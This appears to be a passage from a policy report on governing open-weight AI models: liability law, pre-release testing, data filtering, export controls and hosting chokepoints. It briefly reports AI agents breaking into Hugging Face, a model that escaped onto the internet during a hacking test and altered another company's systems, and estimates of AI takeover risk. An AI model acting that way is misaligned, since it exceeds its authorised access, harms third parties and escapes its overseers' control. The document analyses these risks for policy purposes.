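The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would help the patient's family most. Under the bill, a developer would be liable for harm from a model that was dangerously defective when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way, however careful the developer had been. The developer would escape this strict liability if someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm, and the outcome of the hospital case might depend on that condition. The developer would blame the volunteer who removed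 the refusals, and the family would reply that the model's ability to hack came from its original training.

Under the bill, if a developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, a company that deploys its model could have to pay in its place. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits.

Interest in liability grew in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but legal experts doubted that existing law covered such agents (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori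 Trahan drafted another, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (outlined in Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Most of this debate is about agents that do harm nobody asked for. The hospital's attacker told the model exactly what to do, so a law written for those agents might not help his victims.

Other proposals combine a duty of care with control over release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophe, and would let the government block some releases. The draft would also override state AI laws. So would parts of the Great American AI Act, which would stop states from regulating how companies develop models but not how people use them (Insurance Journal, 2026). Since US tort law is mostly state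 law, the exact wording of any such override could matter greatly to victims.

None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December, and any that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new bills on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

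### Europe's new directive

European victims will soon find it easier to seek compensation, at least in principle. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive now counts software as a product, and its preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), treats AI developers as manufacturers.

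If the attack had happened in Europe, the directive would remove some of the family's difficulties. When a defect and a stranger's act together cause harm, the stranger's part doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. A developer can't disclaim liability in its licence. If the technical evidence is excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the family has shown to be likely. The hospital would get nothing, though, because only individuals can claim and data used for work isn't covered.

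The family would still need to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts will consider foreseeable uses, including some misuse, but the preamble's examples are a machine operator losing concentration and children behaving as children do. Those cases are very different from a man attacking a hospital with a model whose refusals someone has removed. The developer can also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, and it would cite the volunteer's changes.

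The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably protects a university or hobbyist who publishes a model and earns nothing from it. A company that then builds the model into a product it sells can be liable for the model's defects. It is much less clear whether the exclusion covers a developer that gives away its weights but sells access to the same model, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3. Under the preamble, software is commercial if the supplier charges for it or takes personal data in return (except to improve the software's security or compatibility), and free supply can be commercial too. heise's *Software providers beware* reports that the scope of the exemption is still under discussion.

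Other questions are just as open:

- The preamble defines open-source software partly by its openly shared source code. A developer that publishes weights but not its training data may not qualify for the exemption.
- The preamble doesn't count information, or "the mere source code of software", as a product. A developer could argue that a file of weights is closer to information than to a working program.
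- When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer can be liable as well. If a European downloads a Chinese model directly, it is unclear who imported it.

The new rules also don't cover models already in circulation, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Products placed on the market before 9 December stay under the old directive, which dates from 1985 and wasn't written with software in mind. Each member state also has to write the new rules into its own law. By August only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, since updated). In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed France, Spain and Poland among the countries that had made no significant progress.

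The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. That comparison fits a model that malfunctions better than it fits the hospital case, where the model did what its user wanted.

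### Strict liability, near misses and insurance

Weil wants American courts to hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable for the harm it does, as they already do with people who blast rock with dynamite or keep a tiger. Because those activities are abnormally dangerous, the person responsible has to pay for the harm even if he took every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the family would no longer need to prove carelessness, and the developer would have to consider whether to release the model at all, as well as how to test it.

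This wouldn't help if the damage were too large for anyone to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes of that kind. He therefore proposes extra damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. In a simplified form,

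extra damages per near miss = harm in a catastrophe ÷ near misses expected per catastrophe

If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and developers can expect 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the extra damages are $1 billion per near miss. If they can expect only 10, the damages rise to $100 billion, which would bankrupt most developers. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if near misses are rare, and suggests that governments may then need to approve models in advance. The proposal could well fail for biological weapons, because a failed attempt may never be discovered.

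In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also concedes that companies might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. He would have courts charge companies more for accidents whose causes are closely tied to those of a disaster. That would require judges and juries to estimate risks that experts disagree about.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages ten or more times the actual loss would rarely be acceptable. But in 1993 it upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. Weil's proposal depends on courts following the 1993 approach.

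According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would also require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for models that could be more dangerous. Insurance would make more money available to victims, and a developer with safer models might pay lower premiums. Insurers would have trouble setting those premiums because they have almost no record of past losses. Open weights add to the difficulty because neither the insurer nor the developer can reduce the risk from copies already released, whereas the insurer of a hosted model could insist that the developer fix or withdraw it after a month of heavy claims.

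In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. His argument is strongest where developers understand those risks better than regulators do and have enough money to pay.

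### Presuming that the user is liable

Andreessen Horowitz proposes nearly the opposite, that courts presume the user is liable for whatever a model produces at his request. A victim could overcome the presumption when the developer is clearly responsible, for example because it deliberately designed the model for wrongdoing. The firm says this would let developers keep publishing open models and let courts dismiss weak claims before they ruin a start-up.

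This is fair to a developer when someone uses its ordinary model to write a fraudulent email. But it does little for the patient's family, because nobody can find the man they would have a good claim against. The exception is also narrow. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, but defenders need that skill too, so a court probably wouldn't conclude that the company had designed it for crime.

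The firm also wants lawmakers to consider damage caps and a deadline for lawsuits that runs from a model's release, even though copies of an open model may still be in use when the deadline passes. It wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury awarded the patient's family $10 million and found the attacker 90% responsible and the developer 10%, the family could collect $1 million from the developer under the firm's rule. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one defendant, the family could collect all $10 million from the developer.

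Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* takes a position between these two. He would hold each party responsible for the decisions it controlled, and notes that many American states let victims sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who later hurt someone. A hosted service is much like the bar, because it can see what a user is asking for. An open-weight developer never sees its customers, so under this approach it would be responsible mainly for how it tested the model and why it released it.

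### Would the threat of damages deter developers?

Liability is most likely to influence a large company with valuable assets in the country where the harm occurs. But even such a company can't lose more than it owns, like the electricity company in Shavell's example. It could also limit its losses by publishing its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts were willing to hold the parent company liable.

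Damages also come late. Remington's insurers settled more than nine years after the Sandy Hook shooting, while a leading open model may be out of date within months. The executives who approved the model's release may have left the company before any damages are due. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, $1 billion payable in nine years is equivalent to about $424 million today. If the family's case has only a 5% chance of success, the expected cost falls to about $21 million.

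The best open-weight models come from China, where a foreign court's judgment may be hard to enforce. Weil suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments, but China has no obvious reason to sign one that would mostly cost its own companies money. The AI LEAD Act would ban foreign developers without an American agent from deploying their products in the United States. That might keep their models out of American businesses, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading them. If liability persuaded only American developers to hold back their weights, misusers could use Chinese models instead. In December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one.

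Volunteers who modify models are no easier to deter with lawsuits than misusers are, because many are anonymous and few could pay. Making the original developer liable for the volunteers' changes would give it a reason to build models that are harder to alter, but the developer can't supervise or stop the volunteers.

Liability can also prevent releases that would do more good than harm. Weil argues that developers will keep releasing models whose benefits exceed their risks, because they and their customers can afford the expected damages. This holds for a hosted model that customers pay for, but open weights are free. Suppose a release would be worth $500 million to its users, cause $50 million of expected harm, and earn its developer $20 million. Society would gain $450 million, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $30 million, so it would keep the weights private. A government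 could limit the problem by confining strict liability to models that substantially increase people's ability to cause mass harm, which would exempt most open releases.

For those few models, a large enough threat of damages could have much the same effect as a ban. The developer would keep the weights private on the advice of its lawyers or insurers. They would be judging the company's financial risk, which can't exceed what the company is worth, however many people the model might kill.

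## Should a dangerous model be blocked before release?

Liability leaves the decision to publish with the developer. A government could instead require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, and block the release if the model is dangerous. Since nobody can recall a released model, a block before release may be the only way to keep it out of circulation. But a block also prevents every lawful use of the weights, and it may achieve little if another developer publishes a similar model.

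### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied how a government should decide whether to develop a wild area that nobody could restore afterwards. If the government waits, it may learn more about what the land is worth, and it can still build later. If it builds now, it can't act on anything it learns afterwards. Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting therefore has a value of its own, even to someone who is indifferent to risk. They called this quasi-option value, and many writers now call it option value. Waiting has this value only if the step can't be undone and there is more to learn.

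Releasing weights is also irreversible. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 20, but the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case the release would also cause a loss of 1,000. A test costs 2 and is always accurate, and the developer publishes only if the model passes.

| Decision | Expected result if the loss is final | Expected result if recall would cut the loss to 20 |
|---|---|---|
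| Release now | 20 − 5% × 1,000 = −30 | 20 − 5% × 20 = 19 |
| Test first | 95% × 20 − 2 = 17 | 95% × 20 − 2 = 17 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

If a released model could be recalled, the developer would do best to publish at once and fix any problem later. When the loss is permanent, testing before release turns an expected loss of 30 into an expected gain of 17, even though the model is no more likely to be dangerous than in the first case.

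Real tests miss some dangerous models. If this one missed a fifth of them, the expected result of testing would fall from 17 to about 7. If it missed more than about a third, the developer would do better by never publishing than by relying on the test.

Delaying a release also helps only if someone uses the time to study the model's risks. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) notes that researchers mostly study models that are already public. Unless that changes, NTIA warns, evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release.

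Developers can learn more about a model's risks before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) recommends full-access audits, in which testers retrain the model as a misuser would, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testers can remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, which answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because people will remove its safeguards.

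AISI also suggests releasing a model in stages. A developer can first offer it as a hosted service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if nothing alarming happens. Until then, the developer can still withdraw the model. But a few weeks of hosting shows little about what people could do with the model after retraining it, so a staged release can't replace the audit.

### What one release adds

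The example assumes that misusers can't get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. Suppose similar models are already public, so that this release would add only 5% of the final loss, or 50. Releasing now would yield 20 − 5% × 50 = 17.5, slightly more than the 17 from testing first. The developer should then release the model without paying for the test.

However, similar models would also supply much of the benefit. If this release also added only 5% of the benefit, its net benefit would be 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the developer should keep the weights private. If a company discounts its model's danger because similar models exist, it should in fairness discount the benefit too.

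NTIA applied the same standard to both sides. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than with other technology, such as search engines, or with smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond what already released open models make possible.

NTIA found that the evidence in 2024 was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, agree on thresholds and keep the power to act. Its suggestions included tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones, since a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may soon appear in open ones.

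By 2026 several groups were measuring that lag, and AISI had a fairly good picture of open models' hacking abilities. But knowing what a model can do doesn't settle how much risk its release adds, because people disagree about what to compare it with. The better the safeguards on hosted models work, the more risk open weights add. NTIA's third condition also lets small increases in risk add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another.

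In biology, people often offer demonstrations instead of measurements. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. As with SaferAI's tests, this is evidence that the model doesn't refuse, but it doesn't show that the answer was better than a textbook's.

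The trial by Hong and colleagues properly compared people using AI with people using only the internet. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial comparing an unrestricted open model with a safeguarded closed one, though that comparison would be the most useful to a government deciding on a release.

### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer tests honestly, some will misjudge the results, and one mistaken release is enough to make a dangerous model public. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several developers have built similar models that would do more harm than good if published. Each developer decides alone and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe to release.

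| Developers | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If 19 of 20 developers correctly decide against release, the 20th can still release the model, so the most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone. The chances in the table assume that developers make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same tests, they would more often be right or wrong together, and the risk would grow more slowly as the number of developers increased.

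*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives a possible example. Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, a closed model, might help people make weapons. That summer, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored it on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help make a weapon, so the comparison is suggestive at best, as Özcan and colleagues partly acknowledge.

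Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgment of the whole group. If a developer learns that nine rivals have held back similar models, it should find out why before publishing its own. A government could achieve much the same result by giving every developer the same tests and the same pass mark.

If several officials can each veto a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and harmless models stay private. The officials therefore need to make one joint decision.

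### Who should have to prove what

Proposals to control models before release differ most over what to do when the evidence is unclear. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert would make the government prove that a release is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would make the developer show that it is safe enough. Dario Amodei wants tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025) that some dangerous releases may be worth tolerating.

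| Proposal | What has to happen before release | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Buytaert's two-part test | The government proves that release would make a catastrophe much easier and that blocking it would help | The developer may publish |
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | The developer provides credible evidence that it can control the risks | Only vetted people get access |
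| Required testing (Amodei) | Every sufficiently capable model takes safety tests | It depends on the pass mark |
| Greenblatt's approach | The developer tests for weapons risks and filters the training data | Release may be tolerable until models become much more capable |

The worked example helps to choose between Buytaert's rule and the tiered one. Suppose testers put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. If the loss would be 1,000, publishing has an expected result of −80 and makes sense only when the chance of danger is below 2%. Buytaert's rule would still require the government to allow the release, because a 10% chance is hardly clear evidence of danger. But if the release would add a loss of only 50, publishing makes sense up to a 40% chance of danger, and requiring proof of safety would block many worthwhile models.

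Buytaert's rule therefore suits most releases, especially those of models similar to ones already in circulation. It is too lenient for the first open model that might help someone kill many people. The developer of that model should have to show that the danger is small.

Buytaert once favoured something like drug approval for software, but he dropped the comparison because regulators approve a drug for particular uses, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. That range of uses would also make any pass mark hard to set, though less so if the test covered only a few catastrophic uses.

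### Access for some people

Özcan and colleagues would still let developers publish most models openly. For a model that exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only researchers with verified credentials download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous to release at any level of access.

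Downloads for vetted researchers are the weakest part of this proposal. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within a week. Losing control of dangerous weights is worse than losing control of medical records because it exposes everyone, not only the people in the records. A sandbox is much safer because the developer can still close it, although researchers who want to study or alter the model's internals would need one built for that work. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that such systems cost money to run.

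### The same tests for open and closed models

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, supports testing open and closed models alike and wants the government to ban those that fail. He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's systems while Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy finds it absurd that the decision to publish should excuse Meta from testing the next version as rigorously as Muse Spark 1.1.

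He is right, and option value makes the argument stronger, because the test matters more for the version that Meta couldn't withdraw.

His answer to the problem of removable safeguards is less convincing. He says that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. But a company that sells fine-tuning can check the training data and close a customer's account, and it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Full-access audits are a better answer to the problem of removable safeguards.

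### Could a dangerous release still do more good than harm?

Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. Soon afterwards, Greenblatt estimated that publishing models at that level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping all such models closed, with good safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

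Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster. Greenblatt guessed that open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he said killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33 points, or some chance of even deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack.

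Greenblatt still thinks such releases probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%. He believes open models reduce that chance by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He doesn't campaign for these releases, though, because the deaths seem more certain than the benefit.

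His conclusion depends heavily on that 30%. He values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. Someone who agrees with him about pandemics but considers an AI takeover very unlikely should therefore oppose the release.

One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain, but expected researchers to move to larger models. If the reader is right, developers could publish small models and keep the largest ones private, and most of the research would continue. Greenblatt also said that open weights would matter much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, for example through a good sandbox.

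He would oppose releases once models could speed up AI research considerably, perhaps by half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. He also expects open weights to become harder to defend once models can help develop new biological weapons. His defence of open release applies only up to a certain level of ability, and models have improved a great deal since he wrote it.

### What filtering the training data can do

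If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it. Safeguards added after training mostly teach the model not to output dangerous material it has already learned. AISI reports that someone seeking to misuse a model can undo the current versions of these safeguards within minutes, using a few dozen examples.

Researchers from AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with about 7 billion weights, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining. Filtering showed the same tenfold advantage over later defences that Bengio and colleagues report, and the filtered models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

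In the same experiments, filtered models, which had never learned the dangerous material, could still use it when the researchers put it in the prompt. A misuser can therefore make up for some of what the developer removed by connecting a filtered model to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers. He may not know which papers he needs, however, and a knowledgeable model would have helped him most with that.

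Filtering has other limits too:

- Filters miss some dangerous text and remove some harmless text.
- The developer has to filter before training, so it can't use this method to fix a finished model.
- A well-equipped group can retrain the model on the missing material, as someone did with the DNA model Evo within a month.
- It is harder to filter out hacking than biology, because the knowledge needed to find a software flaw is also what a programmer needs to fix it.

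Greenblatt guesses that data filtering or similar methods could cut the risk of biological attacks by a factor of two or three. In the worked example, the expected result of an untested release would be −5 if the final loss were halved and about 3 if it were cut to a third. Both are far below the 17 from testing first, so a developer should test the model as well as filter the data.

### What a block would cost

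NTIA found that open models let organisations with little money take part in AI research, and let hospitals and banks use AI without sending confidential data to another company. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked American lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, partly because they lower the cost of AI (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

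A block would also limit what defenders can do. NTIA describes security tools that companies have built on open models. Like the companies that signed the July letter, it argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. But it adds that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, and a block wouldn't end that research. Giving vetted defenders access to the model could preserve more defensive work.

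Critics also fear that testing rules would concentrate power. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest companies could satisfy might protect those companies from competition without making anyone safer. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

The burden on universities and start-ups depends on which models a rule covers. A rule limited to the few most capable models would rarely require them to test anything. But even if the rule is well written, they could still lose the chance to build on a leading model, which would make them depend more on the companies that sell access to one.

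### Releases from other countries

A government can only block releases by developers it has power over. The best Chinese open-weight models are ahead of the best American ones, so blocking only American releases would add little safety, except where an American model was unusually good at something dangerous.

The reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, argues that an American ban on foreign models would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, because published weights spread worldwide within minutes. MacCarthy replies that an American ban can reach the sites where most people get weights, such as Hugging Face, and the computers they rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run large models. A banned model would become much less convenient to get and use, as illegal drugs and stolen credit cards are.

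MacCarthy's argument for a ban is good when applied to casual misusers but weak when applied to determined ones. He compares the ban to gun control, but a model, unlike a gun, can be copied in minutes. He also mentions copyright infringement, but Sweden's crackdown on file sharing lost most of its effect within a year. A ban would probably reduce fraud and sexual deepfakes more than it would hinder someone planning to start an epidemic.

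MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies need a different solution and hopes for cooperation with China, which was due to begin talks with the United States on AI safety in September. He suggests that the United States require safety tests for any model sold there. Chinese developers who want American customers would then have a reason to take the tests, but a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in America would have little reason to do so.

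Blocking a model's release gives defenders more time, even if a foreign developer publishes a similar model a few months later. That extra time helps far more against hacking than against disease.

### Prior restraint

In the United States, a power to block releases might also violate the First Amendment. Courts there are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid people to publish something without official permission. They usually prefer to punish unlawful speech after it is published.

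The best-known case about software began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program. The State Department refused permission under its export rules. According to Lawfare, a district court held that the program's source code was speech and the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the dispute never produced a binding precedent.

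Weights differ from source code because nobody writes them or can read them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an article about California's SB 1047, argues that weights therefore almost never express anyone's ideas. On this view, a government that restricts dangerous weights is regulating what the weights do, and courts should uphold the restriction if it serves an important purpose and limits speech no more than necessary.

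Another contributor to Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have a strong claim to count as speech because they model human expression, and that a government should therefore need a compelling reason to restrict them. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint.

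The argument that weights are not speech seems stronger, because people want a dangerous model for what it can do, not for any message in its weights. But no American court appears to have decided the question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections in case weights turn out to be speech.

The Supreme Court set out what such protections involve in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. A testing law with these protections would fit well with Buytaert's rule. It would be hard to reconcile with requiring developers to prove that their models are safe, though that requirement makes more sense for the few models that might cause mass death.

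### What the American review covers

As far as is publicly known, the White House's 2026 review system doesn't cover open-weight models. President Trump ordered it in June, and officials presented it to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and that officials didn't clearly define either term. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the threshold for coverage is classified.

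A company can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time it has to store the model securely, limit its employees' access and keep detailed logs. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies were told to hand over models nearly ready to launch. MacCarthy considers the system voluntary in name only, because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls.

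The White House had still not published the framework in October, so most accounts of it come from people who attended briefings. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it remained unclear which models the framework covers, among other things. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, complains that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. However, Fortune notes that the exemption could help companies that publish weights catch up with the leaders, since they face fewer rules.

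Option value is a reason not to exempt open-weight models from government review, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Yet the government exempts them and reviews models that their developers could still withdraw. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Another reason was practical, as a voluntary system was always unlikely to attract Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

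Reviewing closed models can still give officials some warning. If they find that one is dangerously good at biology, they have perhaps a few months before an open model matches it. But the framework gives them no role when an American developer is about to publish that open model.

That could change. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the reviews to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that an exempt model might have to be reviewed if its abilities suddenly improved. Officials would have to notice the improvement before the developer published the weights.

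## What else can limit harm once a model is out?

Even after a developer publishes a dangerous model, a person who wants to misuse it still depends on other people. He usually has to download it from a website, and he may have to rent computers to run it. To make a virus he needs materials, and to break into a company he needs a weakness in its systems. If only a few companies control one of these steps, it is a chokepoint where they can still stop him.

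| Step towards harm | Who can stop it | Who gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the model | Model-sharing sites | Anyone who finds another copy |
| Running the model | Companies that host models or rent out computers | People with their own hardware |
| Getting DNA for a biological weapon | DNA suppliers and makers of DNA-printing machines | Buyers who find a supplier that doesn't check, or who don't need synthetic DNA |
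| Breaking into a computer system | The software's developers and users | Attackers who find a flaw nobody has repaired |

These measures usually affect fewer lawful users than blocking the model would. A check on DNA orders affects only people who buy DNA. Anderljung and Hazell observe that earlier measures tend to prevent more legitimate activity, so they prefer later ones where possible. They would restrict access to a model's abilities mainly when the harm could be severe and later measures don't work well enough.

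### Sites that share models

A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face decides which security checks to run on uploaded files and who may download them. Delisting a model deters casual misusers, but the site also has to recognise altered copies, which have different hashes from the original.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two better methods. Investigators can study a model's "heritage" to work out which earlier model it came from, or a developer can hide a watermark in the weights. People can defeat both with some effort. AISI compares them to fingerprinting and thinks the main difficulty will be building them into the sites that distribute models.

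AISI also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that people abandon the old one sooner. This should work for ordinary users who want a good model, but it won't work for someone who chose the old model because its safeguards were weak, as some users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

### Companies that run models or rent out computers

Many people who use open models never download them. OpenRouter, for example, passes users' requests to companies that run the models. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Each of those requests went through a company that could have recorded or refused it. These figures don't show how many people run models at home, because that use doesn't go through OpenRouter.

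Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. But a misuser will look for a host that doesn't check requests, so a duty to check them would have to cover small hosts and resellers as well as big ones.

A cloud company that only rents out machines can see who pays and how many chips they use, but usually not what they ask the model. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do. A company would have to confirm each customer's identity, find out who is behind a business account, and keep the details in case police ask for them.

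In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained certain large models. The rule never took effect, and the reporting requirement would have missed most misusers, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Someone who rents 20 or 30 chips to run Kimi K3 looks like any small start-up. An identity check would seldom stop him beforehand, but police could use it to identify him, unless he used a stolen account, as some ARTEX users did.

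Someone who runs a model on his own hardware avoids all of these measures. People running models at home are mostly limited to smaller ones, but state hackers and rich gangs can buy the hardware for a large one. If the threat of punishment cannot deter an attacker, these measures can stop him only if he needs someone else to host the model, and he may need so few answers that a smaller model he can run himself is enough.

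Nobody appears to have measured whether hosts' checks on their customers reduce misuse of open models. The closest evidence is Anthropic's reports on attacks it interrupted, which show that a company monitoring its own service can catch some of the people who misuse it.

### Export controls

Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without a licence. Khawam argues that these controls can still reduce the risk after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

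Regulating the weights themselves is a poor way to limit harm after release. American licensing rules for advanced models leave out open weights because nobody can contain them after publication, and the government isn't enforcing those rules even for closed models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

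Controls on companies that host open models are more promising. The order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June treated a foreigner's use of them as an export, even though the weights stayed in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that the same reasoning could apply to many other companies that sell AI over the internet. The government might then forbid American hosts from running a particular open model for foreigners. But an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court, and a company hosting an open model could also rely on the exemption for widely available software. Congress could settle the matter, and in February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described growing interest there in restricting foreigners' remote use of advanced chips.

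The US government can also target developers. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it would almost certainly put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which stops American firms from supplying them without a licence. That might delay a company's next model, but it would not affect copies of models the company has already released.

Critics doubt that any of this works. Truth on the Market argues that the government should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and Lawfare points out that three years of chip controls did not open a lasting gap between American and Chinese models. This is evidence against using controls to hold back a country's industry, but it is weaker evidence that a host can't turn away a criminal.

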